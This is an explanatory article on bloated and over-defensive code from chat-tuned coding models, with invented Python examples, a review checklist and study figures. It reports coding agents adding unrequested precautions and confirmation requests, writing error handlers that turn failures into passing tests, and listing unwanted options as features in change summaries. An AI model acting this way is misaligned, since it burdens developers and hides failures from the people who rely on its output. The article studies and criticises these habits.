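# Bloated and overly defensive code from chat-tuned coding models

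## What the habits are and how coding models are trained

People often complain that chat-tuned coding models write bloated and overly defensive code. These are language models that developers first train on existing text, then train to answer requests for code in ways that people or automated graders rate well. They often write more code than the job needs. Some of the extra code only adds reading time, but some hides failures by keeping the program running after they occur.

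The Python function below, invented for illustration, should convert a dollar price into euros:

```python
def price_in_euros(dollars):
    try:
        return dollars * fetch_exchange_rate("USD", "EUR")
    except Exception:
        return dollars
```

The third line looks up the day's rate from an outside service and multiplies the price by it. If the service is down, the lookup fails, `except Exception` catches the error, and the function returns the dollar figure unchanged. An item that should cost the euro equivalent of 100 dollars goes on sale for 100 euros. If the model got the name of the lookup function wrong, this happens on every call, because Python raises an error for an unknown name only when it reaches that line, and the handler catches that error too.

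Nobody notices, because a hundred euros is a plausible price for a hundred-dollar item. Every page loads, the error log stays empty, and a test that checks only for a positive number passes. The mistake may turn up months later as a discrepancy in the accounts, far from the line that caused it. Without the `try` and `except` lines, the first failed lookup would have stopped the sale with an error message showing where the fault was.

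### Exceptions, callers, tests and pull requests

The function discards an exception, which is a signal that an operation failed. An exception that the function does not catch passes to the caller, the code that called the function and is waiting for its result, which here is perhaps a checkout page. It then passes to the caller's own caller, and so on, until some code catches it or the program ends. The checkout page might reasonably respond by showing the price in dollars with a note or asking the customer to try again, but it can't do either if it receives only the number 100.

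Exceptions are therefore part of careful programming. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), which proposes using language models to add missing exception code to existing programs, gives the usual argument that an explicit signal lets callers respond and prevents later failures that are hard to diagnose. In one of its examples, from a Java project, the code halts with an error if someone tries to initialise the same component twice. A handler can be just as legitimate when it does something useful. The currency function is at fault because it swallows an error, which means it catches the error but neither repairs it nor passes it on.

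A function like this ordinarily goes through testing and review before it reaches users. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. It misses the currency bug unless one of the tests simulates a failed lookup and checks that the function raises an error. Review happens through a pull request, a proposed code change that someone submits before it becomes part of the project. Increasingly, the submitter is a coding agent, a model that reads files, edits them and runs commands over many steps. The reviewer can see the handler but may well mistake it for sensible caution.

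### Four habits and two kinds of cost

Four habits account for most of the complaint. A needless abstraction is a class, layer, option or helper that isn't needed to meet any current requirement. A padding comment repeats what the code already says. A broad exception handler catches all or nearly all kinds of exceptions instead of only those it can deal with. A silent fallback is a substitute value or code path that the program uses after a failure without reporting the failure to the caller.

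The currency function contains both a broad handler and a silent fallback. The two often appear together, but either can occur alone. A broad handler at the outermost level of a program may record the error and shut down cleanly, hiding nothing. A settings lookup that returns zero whenever an entry is missing is a silent fallback without a handler, and it does the same damage in a single expression.

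Needless abstractions and padding comments bloat code, so everyone who opens the file has more to read and every later change has more code to work around. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for software work, gives these reasons for one of the assistant's standing instructions and remarks that language models tend to over-engineer by adding helper classes and levels of indirection. That remark is a designer's observation, not a measured result. A rule against padding comments need not exclude documentation, and the same instructions require full documentation on public methods because other developers depend on them.

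Bloat can also build on itself. The Hacker News commenter pornel describes models that respond to each limitation of a poor first approach with a workaround. If the user complains about speed, the model adds special fast paths and custom data structures, then more code to patch the problems those create. If the user complains about bugs, it may write ten bespoke tests for each one. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *SlopCodeBench* by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs. They distinguish redundant or duplicated lines from complexity that accumulates in a few large functions, and note that the share of tests passed can hold steady while the code becomes harder to extend.

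Over-defensive code does a different kind of harm. A swallowed error may do no damage for months and then a lot at once, and it hurts the people relying on the output, who have probably never seen the code. Bloat and over-defence can overlap. A fragment that Orlanski and colleagues give as typical rebuilds a list by hand where a built-in filter would do, and checks for an empty list on every pass, so the checks are both defensive and clutter. But a program can have three pointless layers of classes and still fail visibly, and a one-word default value is enough to hide an outage.

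Looking for long code can miss over-defence. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses a language model to explain why a correct patch (a set of edits that solves the problem) is longer than a reference patch. One of the five permitted reasons is "overly defensive", which covers error handling, type checks, input validation and fallback paths that the reference patch lacks. The instructions distinguish this from doing more than the task asked. The scheme is useful for sorting surplus code, but it assumes the reference patch is minimal and optimal, and it examines only longer patches, so it misses a short silent fallback in a short patch.

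Passing tests give little reassurance on either count. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks in which the instructions or project files already showed that some precaution was unnecessary. Of the runs in which an agent took the precaution anyway, 92.7% still passed the check for task completion. These precautions included making backups, repeating tests and asking the user to confirm a settled decision, as well as adding guards to the code, so the figure doesn't measure the share of bad exception handlers that get through testing. It does show how seldom a pass-or-fail check detects unnecessary caution in general.

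### How the models learn to write code

These models are trained in several stages, each with a different standard for a good answer. Karpathy (2025) says in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that all the labs used the same recipe at the start of 2025: pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards became a major new stage during that year.

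In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, including existing source code. Patterns that are common in that code become likely in the model's output. The model learns from carefully reviewed libraries and also from tutorials that wrap everything in an exception handler to keep a beginner's script from crashing. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything after it. A pretrained model can continue text plausibly, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning narrows this gap by training the model on requests paired with suitable answers.

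In preference learning, the coding model produces two or more answers to one request, and a person marks which is better. Collecting these judgements for every training step would take too long, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. The reward model scores each new answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In some versions, an LLM judge, a language model given grading instructions, compares the answers instead of a person. Either way, the training signal reflects how good an answer seems to the person or model reading it, and that reader may never have run or maintained the code.

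Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program, rather than an opinion, to score a model's output. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's account, in which models trained this way on material such as maths and code puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning. For code, the program is typically a test suite. The model attempts a task, the tests run, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. No one needs to look at the code, which makes the method practical on a very large scale. It also means that a needless class or a redundant comment does not lower the reward unless the designers add a penalty for it.

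Each stage could contribute to these habits. Human code already contains them, graders may reward code that looks thorough, and an error handler can turn a crash into a passed test. By Raschka's account, development focused on human feedback in 2022 and on verifiable rewards in 2025. The best-known complaint about over-defensive code dates from 2025 and blames reinforcement learning, but a model released that year had been through all the stages, so the date alone can't show which one is responsible.

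### The complaint about exceptions

Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at Tesla and OpenAI, gave the complaint its popular wording in a post on X on 9 October 2025. Karpathy (2025) wrote that he did not know what the labs were doing to models during reinforcement learning, but that the models were "mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He added that exceptions are a normal part of a healthy development process, and invited readers to sign a mock welfare petition for better rewards when exceptions occur. A saved copy of the page shows nearly 6,900 likes.

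A companion post showed a function for dividing one number by another, with excessive checks and warnings. Programmers on the forum Hacker News criticized it in a thread preserved in a copy on the site frontpage. The function returns infinity whenever the numerator is extremely large, so a huge number divided by itself gives infinity instead of one. It also rejects tiny divisors before checking for division by zero, so that check can never run.

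Some commenters took the code for ordinary model output, and a few attributed it to Claude, Anthropic's model. Karpathy then explained in the thread that the function was a joke, exaggerated to illustrate the point, and linked to the ChatGPT conversation that had produced it. So the most widely shared example of over-defensive code was requested as satire, and it is not evidence of what a model writes when someone simply asks for division.

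The replies are better evidence, because many describe the writers' own work. One developer who answered Karpathy on X reported that models catch unexpected values and insert fake ones so that a function can never fail. In the frontpage copy of the other discussion, a programmer who builds data pipelines objects to code that looks up a required setting and, if it is missing, prints a message and returns "False". A plain lookup would have failed at once and named the missing entry. Another has to keep reminding Claude to write code that fails fast, meaning that it stops with a clear error at the point where something is wrong. Others complain about bloat. One commenter most wants models to stop creating classes with "Service" in the name where functions would do, and another quotes a code comment that merely restates the line below it, which returns the result.

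Some people saw benefits in these habits. A developer who had struggled with earlier models swallowing exceptions welcomed the defensive TypeScript that a newer one wrote. On Hacker News, one participant argued that heavy checking is right for safety-critical software when the caller cannot be relied on to catch an exception. Another gave the example of a failing hard drive, where the user wants to rescue as many files as possible, so one bad file should not end the job. The person who quoted the worst example of redundant comments had also found that such comments help models make later changes.

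All of this evidence is anecdotal. People who had never met the problem had little reason to reply, those who did reply were reading one another's replies, and hardly anyone gave the prompt behind the code. Likes on a funny post can mean either recognition or amusement. The replies do show that a number of working programmers independently found the joke familiar enough to answer with specific cases, but they don't show how common the problem is, and they are weakest as evidence for comparing products. Two commenters in the frontpage copy said that Claude had the problem and OpenAI's GPT models did not. Luo and colleagues, who cite Karpathy's post among their reasons for studying the subject, tested four Claude and four GPT models a year later and found unnecessary precautions in all eight. Those models were newer and the test covered far more than exception handling, so the result does not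 refute what the two commenters had seen in 2025, but it does make a fault peculiar to one company seem unlikely.

Karpathy is guessing at the cause in his post. He is well informed, but he already had a settled view of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"* reports his long-standing doubts about reward functions, which he considers unreliable and easy to game. Dwarkesh introduces *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* as an interview in which Karpathy explains why reinforcement learning is terrible and everything else is much worse. The Hacker News commenters did not agree on one cause. Some suspected rewards for passing tests, others blamed raters who were not expert programmers, and several pointed out that human beginners were swallowing errors long before models did.

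## Recognising the habits in a code change

A reviewer reading line by line can miss the bloat in a code change because most of the lines look reasonable on their own. The unnecessary code is easier to see if the reviewer works out what the change is for before looking at how it works.

1. **State the requirement in one sentence.** It should come from the original request, not from the summary submitted with the change. A coding agent that added an option nobody wanted may well list it there as a feature.
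2. **Mark every line that the requirement does not need.** The test is whether the code would still meet that sentence if the line were gone. A mark is only a question at this stage, because requests rarely spell out the safeguards that a program needs.
3. **Ask of each error handler what the caller learns when the operation fails.** The caller might get an exception, a value that plainly means "no answer", or a value that looks like a normal result. A value that looks normal is the dangerous outcome. Default values need the same question, since they can hide a failure without any handler.

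Luo and colleagues had an LLM judge follow similar steps, in a similar order, to examine their coding agents. The judge identified what the task required, looked for precautions beyond that, and assessed whether each one would become reasonable if the evidence against it were missing. Its verdicts matched those of human experts in 96.5% of 200 runs held back for checking. However, the judge had a card listing the necessary work for each task, whereas a reviewer has to work that out from the request and the surrounding code.

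### One lookup, written twice

Suppose an online shop needs exchange rates from an outside service. The requirement is: given two currency codes, return the current rate from the service. This invented function does that and little else:

```python
def exchange_rate(base, target):
    """Return how many units of target one unit of base buys."""
    reply = requests.get(f"{RATES_URL}/{base}", timeout=5)
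    reply.raise_for_status()
    return reply.json()["rates"][target]
```

The line in triple quotes is a docstring, a description attached to the function. The next line uses `requests`, a Python library for fetching data over the web, to get the service's rates, and stops waiting if the service sends nothing for five seconds. `raise_for_status` raises an exception if the service returns an error code. The last line selects the rate for the target currency. The function has no exception handler, so every failure reaches the caller. If the service is down, the caller gets a connection error. If someone types "EURO" instead of "EUR", the caller gets an error that names "EURO".

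Short code can still contain precautions. The time limit and the status check are both worth keeping, although a strict reader would mark them because the requirement mentions neither. Without the time limit, the shop could wait indefinitely for an answer, and without the status check, an error reply could cause a more confusing failure on the next line.

The second version, also invented, does the same job in the style that programmers complain about. Here `logger` writes messages to the program's log.

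```python
class ExchangeRateService:
    """Service class for exchange rates."""

    def __init__(self, timeout=5, use_cache=False):
        self.timeout = timeout
        self.use_cache = use_cache

    def get_rate(self, base, target):
        # Validate the base currency
        if base is None or not isinstance(base, str):
            logger.warning("Invalid base currency")
            return 1.0

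        try:
            # Send a request to the rates service
            reply = requests.get(f"{RATES_URL}/{base}", timeout=self.timeout)
            # Check that the request succeeded
            reply.raise_for_status()
            # Get the rates from the reply
            rates = reply.json().get("rates", {})
            # Return the rate for the target currency
            return rates.get(target, 1.0)
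        except Exception as e:
            # Log the error and return a default rate
            logger.warning(f"Could not fetch rate: {e}")
            return 1.0
```

If the shop takes every base currency from a fixed list of codes and no caller changes the time limit, nearly everything the second version adds gets a mark.

| Addition | What it does | Reason to mark it |
|---|---|---|
| `class ExchangeRateService` | Wraps one function in a class | The object holds nothing that a plain function would lack |
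| The class docstring | Repeats the class name in words | It leaves out which way the rate runs |
| `timeout=5` as an option | Lets callers adjust the time limit | No caller does |
| `use_cache=False` | Stores a setting | No line ever reads it |
| The check on `base` | Tests that the code is text | It always is, and the `None` test is redundant because `None` is not text |
| Six `#` comments | Describe the lines below them | The lines are already clear |
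| `.get("rates", {})` | Substitutes an empty set of rates | It hides a malformed reply |
| `.get(target, 1.0)` | Substitutes 1.0 for a missing currency | It hides a wrong currency code and logs nothing |
| `except Exception` | Catches any failure in the block | It also catches mistakes in the shop's own code |
| The last warning and `return 1.0` | Logs the failure and makes up a rate | The caller gets what looks like a real rate |

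When the service is down, this version misprices goods just as the earlier euro function did. The checkout page can't prevent this by rejecting 1.0, because 1.0 is sometimes the correct rate, as with the Bahamian dollar, which is pegged one to one to the US dollar. The code "EURO" also produces 1.0, and in that case nothing is logged.

### Needless abstraction

The usual signs are a class with a constructor and one method, a helper that only passes its arguments on, and an option that every caller leaves at its default. A quick search of the project for the name usually shows whether the code is needed. In the example, `use_cache` appears only where the constructor accepts and stores it.

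A class with the same structure would make sense if it needed to keep something between calls, such as an open connection to the service or a cache of recent rates, or if the surrounding framework accepted only classes. The number of methods doesn't show whether the class is needed, so a reviewer has to check what the object keeps between calls and what code creates it.

The most obvious drawback is that everyone who wants a rate must now create an object first. The unused option can cause a worse problem, because a developer who finds the lookups slow may set `use_cache=True`, see no error, and wrongly believe the shop is now caching rates.

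### Padding comments

A comment is padding if a reader would learn just as much from the code without it. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment on pairs of repositories. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had to strip redundant comments from one side of the pairs. They removed section banners, paraphrases of the line below, long docstrings on private helper functions and debugging leftovers, all of which a reviewer can also look for in a code change.

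The docstring in the short version of the lookup is useful, though it looks like padding, because it states the direction of the rate. Rates can run in either direction, and the function's name doesn't show which one it returns, so a programmer who guessed wrong would divide where they should multiply. The long version has six comments and a docstring, but none of them states the direction.

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example of the difference. A model asked for a function that classifies a number wrote a comment about checking whether the number is greater than 0, above a line that does exactly that. When asked for a more readable version, the model dropped that comment and added one explaining that the code treats zero separately because zero has no sign, which is a reason the code alone does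 not give.

Padding can also mislead. In the long lookup, the comment "Return the rate for the target currency" is above a line that returns 1.0 when there is no such rate. A hurried reader may trust the comment and miss the default.

Models differ widely in how much they comment. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026) found that when the prompt gave no instruction about commenting, comments made up 0.6% of the code tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and 39.5% of those from Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found a similar split in agents' contributions to real projects. Comments made up between 4% and 8% of the added code in the median change from Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor, while the median change from Codex, Devin or a human had none. These figures count useful comments as well as padding, so they don't establish which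 agent pads most. They do mean, however, that a lack of comments doesn't indicate that a person wrote the change.

### Checks for inputs that cannot occur

A check is suspect when earlier code has already ruled out the case it tests for. Common examples are a test for `None` on a value that the previous line created, a type check on an argument whose type the language already restricts, and the same validation at three levels of the program. A reviewer can confirm that a check is unnecessary by tracing the value back to where it enters the program. In the shop, every base currency comes from a fixed list, so the branch that rejects non-text values never runs.

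Coding agents often add such precautions even when they have evidence that the precautions are unnecessary. In one part of their benchmark, Luo and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the project files or instructions showed that a certain failure could not happen. Averaged over eight models, agents guarded against the failure in 39.2% of runs without that evidence and 30.2% of runs with it. These precautions included more than input checks. The small gap suggests that agents make little use of evidence that a danger is absent.

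The same lines can be essential where data arrives from outside, such as a form where a customer types a currency code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) draws this distinction in its instructions for defensive programming. The agent is told to validate input where it enters, to avoid scattering checks through the code, and to test legitimate inputs again afterwards, because a check that rejects a valid case is a new bug. For example, if a model adds a rule that currency codes must have three letters, the code will wrongly reject USDT, a cryptocurrency with a four-letter code, once the shop starts accepting it.

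The check in the long lookup would do harm even if it ran. It returns 1.0, so an invalid currency would produce a wrong price instead of an error.

A reviewer looking for unnecessary checks should also look for missing ones. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied 86,726 pieces of model-written code in four compiled languages and observed that the code often lacked basic input validation or checks on memory use. They included only code that had failed to compile or had crashed, so their sample can't show how often working code has the same gap. It does show that the models' caution can be misplaced as well as excessive. For example, a program may check whether a value is text when it always is, but not limit the length of input from an unknown user.

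### Handlers that catch everything

A broad handler is usually recognisable by its opening words, such as `except Exception` or a bare `except:` in Python, or `catch (Exception e)` in Java. A long `try` block is another sign. The one in the lookup covers sending the request, checking the status, decoding the reply and choosing the currency. These steps can fail for different reasons and may need different responses. The lookup's handler, like the one in the euro function, also hides plain mistakes such as a wrong name.

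A reviewer has to read the body of an exception handler to tell whether it is overly defensive, because a legitimate handler at the outermost level of a program may begin with the same words.

Models can also be too general when they raise exceptions. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models writing Java often threw a plain `Exception` instead of a specific kind. This was among the most frequent warnings that SonarQube, a static analyser (a tool that looks for likely defects without running the code), gave for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B. To handle a plain `Exception`, a caller has to catch every other kind along with it. The paper suggests that a model needs to know how the whole application handles errors before it can choose a specific kind, and may not have that context. That is an interpretation of the warnings, and newer models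 may do better.

### Errors raised and caught on the spot

Some code raises an exception and catches it again a line later. The Python below adapts a real example to the exchange-rate lookup:

```python
if target not in rates:
    logger.error(f"No rate for {target}")
    try:
        raise ValueError("Unknown currency")
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

`pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing, so the last four lines have no effect. The program logs the problem and carries on as if the rate existed. The original comes from The Daily WTF, a website about bad code, where a reader named Ronan sent in the work of a colleague who relied on a language model. That code logged an error when a record lacked a required field, then raised and discarded a `ValueError` in the same way. The site's writer didn't object to the logging and guessed that the rest probably came from telling a model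 to raise an error if the field is missing. The code matches that instruction literally. This is one anecdote, and nobody published the prompt, but the pattern is distinctive enough to search for.

The harm is that a reviewer who looks for the word `raise` will find it, and may wrongly conclude that the error for an unknown currency reaches the caller.

Catching one exception in order to raise another is different, and often helpful:

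```python
except KeyError as error:
    raise ValueError(f"No rate for {target}") from error
```

The important thing is whether an exception leaves the function. Here one still does, now with a message that explains the problem to the caller, and Python keeps the original error attached for debugging.

### Made-up values, with or without a warning

The lookup's last two lines log a warning and return 1.0. This is easy to approve in review because the warning seems to report the failure properly. But someone may not read the log until the next morning, and the checkout page must detect the failure before it charges the customer. Reviewers can spot this pattern by looking for a log message followed by a returned constant, typically zero, one, an empty string or an empty list.

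Other fallbacks leave no message. In Python they include `.get()` with a default value, an `or` followed by a constant, and options such as `errors="ignore"`, which drops any characters that Python can't decode. These fit inside an ordinary line, so a reviewer who reads only the `try` blocks will miss them.

Many defaults are correct, and a reviewer can ask whether a given default is true of the missing item. A program that counts words can use `counts.get(word, 0)` because a word that has not appeared has a count of zero. A missing exchange rate, however, can't be assumed to be 1.0. The code could instead return yesterday's rate with its date, so that the checkout page can accept or reject a day-old rate.

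### How often each kind turns up

Two studies from 2026 sorted the problems in model-written code by hand or by machine. Ye and colleagues compared individual Python functions written by models and by humans. They collected 2,735 tasks, 1,000 from real open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a site of programming puzzles, each with a human solution written before 2022. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, solved the same tasks. The researchers rated the readability of every solution with a scoring program they had trained on human judgements. The ratings were close on average, with model code scoring higher in 57.5% of comparisons on the project tasks and 51.2% on the puzzles.

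The researchers paired the most readable of five model solutions for each task with the human one, then drew 500 pairs at random from each source. Two of them read every pair and labelled the problems in whichever piece had scored lower. The human code scored lower in 733 pairs and the model code in 267, partly because the comparison used only the best of the five model solutions. The labels covered nine kinds of problem known from earlier research, and one piece could have several. The researchers found no cases of one kind, excessive dependence between parts of a program.

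| Problem | Labels on model code | Labels on human code |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive complexity | 48 | 41 |
| Redundant comments | 24 | 3 |
| Poor naming | 21 | 22 |
| Poor structure | 16 | 24 |
| Inconsistent style | 15 | 58 |
| Missing explanations | 10 | 60 |
| Unexplained constants | 8 | 7 |
| Duplicated code | 2 | 6 |

Excessive complexity accounts for a third of the labels on model code, and redundant comments for a sixth. In human code, the main failings are missing explanations and inconsistent style, and redundant comments almost never occur. Reviewers who learned on human code may therefore look for missing explanations and overlook unnecessary complexity and comments.

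The researchers also noted three problems in model code that were missing from their list: unexplained calls to outside libraries, several variables doing the job of one, and unnecessary blank lines. All these counts show the mix of problems in the less readable code, not how common each problem is in general. The study covered only single functions, so it offers little evidence about surplus classes, and it offers none about swallowed errors because none of its nine categories covers error handling. It also found that the wording of the prompt had a modest effect.

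In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied patches to existing projects, and their categories include over-defence. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problem reports in Python projects, and compared each successful agent patch with the human patch that the project accepted. Before measuring length, they removed new files, changes to tests and anything not written in Python. For every model, more than 15% of successful patches were still more than 1.5 times as long as the human ones. Models that solved more problems did not write noticeably shorter patches, and newer models tended to write longer ones.

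Two LLM judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then labelled each patch that was longer than its human counterpart. A patch could receive several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Label | What it covers | Share of longer patches |
|---|---|---|
| Verbose implementation | The same fix in more code, such as a hand-written loop in place of a built-in function | About 60% |
| Scope creep | Unrequested features, reformatting, edits to unrelated files | 50–65% |
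| Overly defensive | Handlers, type checks, validation and fallbacks that the human patch lacks | 20–30% |
| Excessive documentation | Comments on obvious code, notes about what changed | 20–30% |
| Over-engineered | New classes, options and wrappers that the fix does not need | About 10% |

Most of the surplus is therefore wordiness and unrequested edits, which a reviewer can find by checking each line against the requirement. The figure for over-engineering is probably too low, because needless classes in their own files were dropped before the comparison. Agents also have less occasion to invent structure when fixing bugs than when writing a new program.

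Both judges also found at least one difference in behaviour from the human patch in 57% of the patches that passed the tests. Around a third of patches differed in unusual cases such as empty inputs and errors. This category includes suppressing an exception that the human patch lets through. Some of these differences will be legitimate, since problem reports often don't specify how to handle such cases.

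## Deciding whether a check, handler or fallback is needed

A safeguard that goes beyond the request may still be worth keeping, and deleting one by reflex can do real damage. Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCode*, a benchmark for coding agents, list the removal of guards as a distinct way for a bug fix to go wrong. One of their examples is deleting the check that a user's account is active. Four questions, asked in this order, settle most cases:

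1. Can this failure happen here?
2. Can this code repair it?
3. Will the caller find out?
4. Is a wrong answer worse than no answer?

One way to find out whether a guard is needed is to remove it and try to trigger the failure it guards against. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* applies a similar principle to the tests that agents write for their own bug fixes, giving no credit for a test that passes both with and without the fix. Being unable to trigger a failure proves little if it depends on a rare event such as a network outage, which a reviewer should assume will happen. But if the surrounding code makes the failure impossible, the guard can be removed. If a later change might make the failure possible again, an assertion can replace the guard. For example, `assert quantity > 0` stops the program if the quantity is zero or less. Python skips assertions in optimised mode, so they don't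 reliably protect against bad data from customers.

Repairing a failure means still delivering what the caller asked for, for example by retrying or reading an identical copy from another server. Code deep inside a program seldom has enough information to do more than that. A currency lookup can't determine whether the rate is for a binding invoice or a rough estimate on a product page, so it can't choose a substitute that suits both. Sonwane and colleagues similarly say that good error handling deals with expected failures at the correct layer of the program, uses a suitable fallback if there is one, and doesn't swallow unexpected exceptions.

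If the code can't repair the failure, it has to report it to the caller. The same questions then apply in the caller, where more information is often available.

Whether a wrong answer is worse than none depends on what people will do with it. A wrong price on an invoice costs somebody money, while a grey box in place of a missing photograph does almost no harm. Deciding requires knowing what the result is for, which can't be determined from the programming language or the function's own code. A model that has seen only one file may not have that information.

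### Four cases

A program needs to check untrusted input, such as a quantity that a customer types into an order form. The value may be missing, negative or absurdly large, by accident or on purpose. The program can repair trivial faults such as a stray space, but it can't determine what quantity the customer meant by "-5", so it should reject the order with a message that names the field. Replacing the value with 1 would keep the program running but ship goods the customer didn't order.

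**A network timeout.** Outside services do time out, and a second attempt often succeeds. This invented function makes three attempts at the exchange-rate lookup:

```python
def rate_with_retry(base, target):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return exchange_rate(base, target)
        except requests.Timeout:
            if attempt == 2:
                raise
            time.sleep(2 ** attempt)
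```

The code waits one second after the first timeout and two after the second. If the third attempt also times out, `raise` passes the exception to the caller. The handler catches only timeouts, so a misspelt name or an invalid currency code still causes an immediate error. Retrying a rate lookup is harmless, but retrying a payment could charge the card twice, because a timeout doesn't show whether the first request got through. A payment retry is safe only if the bank can recognise a repeated request.

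One internal function in the shop multiplies a quantity by a price, and its only caller has already converted both to numbers, so a test for missing values there can't catch anything. If a later change lets a missing value through, the multiplication will probably fail with an error close to the mistake, which is more useful than a fallback total of zero.

**An optional display feature.** A product page includes a panel of related items, which comes from a separate service. When that service fails, the page can't repair the panel, but it can leave it out:

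```python
try:
    related = fetch_related_items(product)
except RelatedItemsError:
    logger.exception("Related items unavailable")
    related = []
```

This fallback is right because the customer came to see the product, and a page without the panel is better than an error message. The log entry matters because otherwise the panel could stay missing for months. The handler belongs in the page code, which can show nothing when the related items are unavailable. If it were inside `fetch_related_items`, a stock planner calling the same function would also get an empty list and might treat the product as having no related items.

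### What a hidden failure costs

In a hypothetical example, a company sends 10,000 invoices a day, each of which needs an exchange rate, and 0.2% of the lookups fail. If the program substitutes a rate of 1.0 for each failure, it sends 20 wrong invoices a day, or 600 if nobody notices for 30 days.

Letting the lookup raise an exception produces late invoices instead of wrong ones. How many depends on where the exception stops. If the program handles each invoice separately, it sets aside the 20 that fail and sends the rest. If nothing catches the exception, the whole run stops at the first failed lookup, on average after about 500 invoices, and some 9,500 go out late. Suppose that correcting a wrong invoice costs 40 euros, a late one costs 5 euros, and someone fixes the crash on the first day:

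| Response to a failed lookup | Invoices affected | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute 1.0, found after 1 day | 20 wrong | 800 |
| Substitute 1.0, found after 30 days | 600 wrong | 24,000 |
| Stop only the affected invoice, found on day 1 | 20 late | 100 |
| Stop the whole run, found on day 1 | About 9,500 late | 47,500 |

Stopping only the affected invoice is by far the cheapest option. A silent substitute that lasts 30 days would be cheaper only if a late invoice cost more than 30 times as much as a wrong one.

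At these prices, though, stopping the whole run costs about twice as much as a month of wrong invoices, and the hidden fault becomes more expensive only on day 60. If errors stay hidden for 30 days, the two cost the same when a wrong invoice is about 16 times as expensive as a late one, and the crash is cheaper only above that ratio. So "let it crash" is poor advice if one bad item stops thousands of good ones from being processed. The program needs a handler around each invoice that records the failure and moves on to the next, so that a person can deal with the 20 that remain.

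The comparison can also reverse when the substitute is nearly right. If yesterday's rate differs from today's by 0.3%, a 1,000-euro invoice is off by about 3 euros, which the company and its customers might accept if the invoice gives the date of the rate. It can also reverse when a delay would do more harm than an inexact value. A navigation app that loses its satellite signal should keep showing the last known position, marked as old, because a driver at a junction can't wait for the exact position.

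Retrying gets past many brief faults, but you still have to decide what happens in an outage. If each of three attempts failed independently 0.2% of the time, all three would fail about once in 125 million lookups, or once in 34 years for this company. Real failures cluster, though, because a service that is down now will probably still be down three seconds later.

### Making the bad state impossible

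Sometimes a better design can rule out a possible failure instead of defending against it. In *The Coming Loop* (June 2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, argues that coding models neglect this option and tend to add a defence at the place where they notice a failure. Where a system depends on strict rules about its data, he wants the design to make malformed data impossible to express, or at least impossible to save.

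The shop's currency codes can illustrate the difference. If the program stores them as ordinary text, any function might receive "EURO", and a model may add a check and a default to each one. The alternative is to define the permitted currencies once and convert the customer's text on arrival:

```python
class Currency(Enum):
    USD = "USD"
    EUR = "EUR"
    GBP = "GBP"

currency = Currency(form["currency"])
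```

`Enum` is Python's way of defining a fixed set of values. The last line raises an exception for "EURO" because no such member exists, so functions that receive a `Currency` don't need to check the spelling. Python won't stop a programmer from passing plain text to those functions, but a type checker, which inspects the code before it runs, can report the mistake.

A database can reject any invoice that has no currency. Once someone has also corrected the old records, programs that read invoices don't need a default currency. This is more work than adding `or "USD"` to the line that crashed, and it involves files that a model fixing one error may not have opened.

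Ronacher adds that even when a developer steers a model to such a design, the model still writes handlers for errors that the design has made impossible. He expects the problem to grow when people run agents in loops, where a program keeps sending the agent back to a task until a completion test passes. Each pass may add another small defence, making the system look more robust but harder to understand. He also worries about junior programmers, because a model will give them convincing reasons for its precautions if they question it.

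His evidence is his own experience, which he describes as partly a matter of taste, and he gives no counts. Sonwane and colleagues offer a little independent support. They had a language model sort 100 incorrect Python patches by type, and one of the common types was changing the wrong part of the program, which includes correcting a function's output when the fault is in its input. But these were failed patches, mostly from small or older models, so they don't show how often a current model makes the same mistake in code that works.

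His argument has a limit, since a design can exclude an invoice without a currency but not a broken network cable or a customer who types nonsense. Some code still has to check what arrives from outside. The complaint also may not apply to every newer model. Three months later, in *Astra for Coding* (2026), he tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and complained mainly about cramped, unreadable code, with several statements on one line and unexplained numbers in place of names.

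### Evidence that models also defend too little

If models simply added too many safeguards, removing some would be the whole remedy. Several studies have found safeguards missing instead.

Nogueira and colleagues studied 86,726 failing programs that seven models had written for programming-contest problems, and found that the programs often lacked input validation. Of these, 52,669 failed to compile, mostly for reasons that have little to do with caution, such as a missing import or mismatched types. The evidence about missing checks comes mainly from the other 34,057, which compiled but failed while running. With ordinary prompts, reaching outside the bounds of a list or a block of memory was the most common runtime error in C++ (60% of runtime errors), C (about half) and Java (46%), and the second most common in Rust (28%).

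In one of the study's Java examples, a loop reads the entry two places before the current one without checking that it exists. A check would prevent the crash, but one could equally call the bug a mistake in the algorithm. The study uses contest programs, whose input is guaranteed to follow a set format, so it offers only indirect evidence about how models handle hostile or malformed data.

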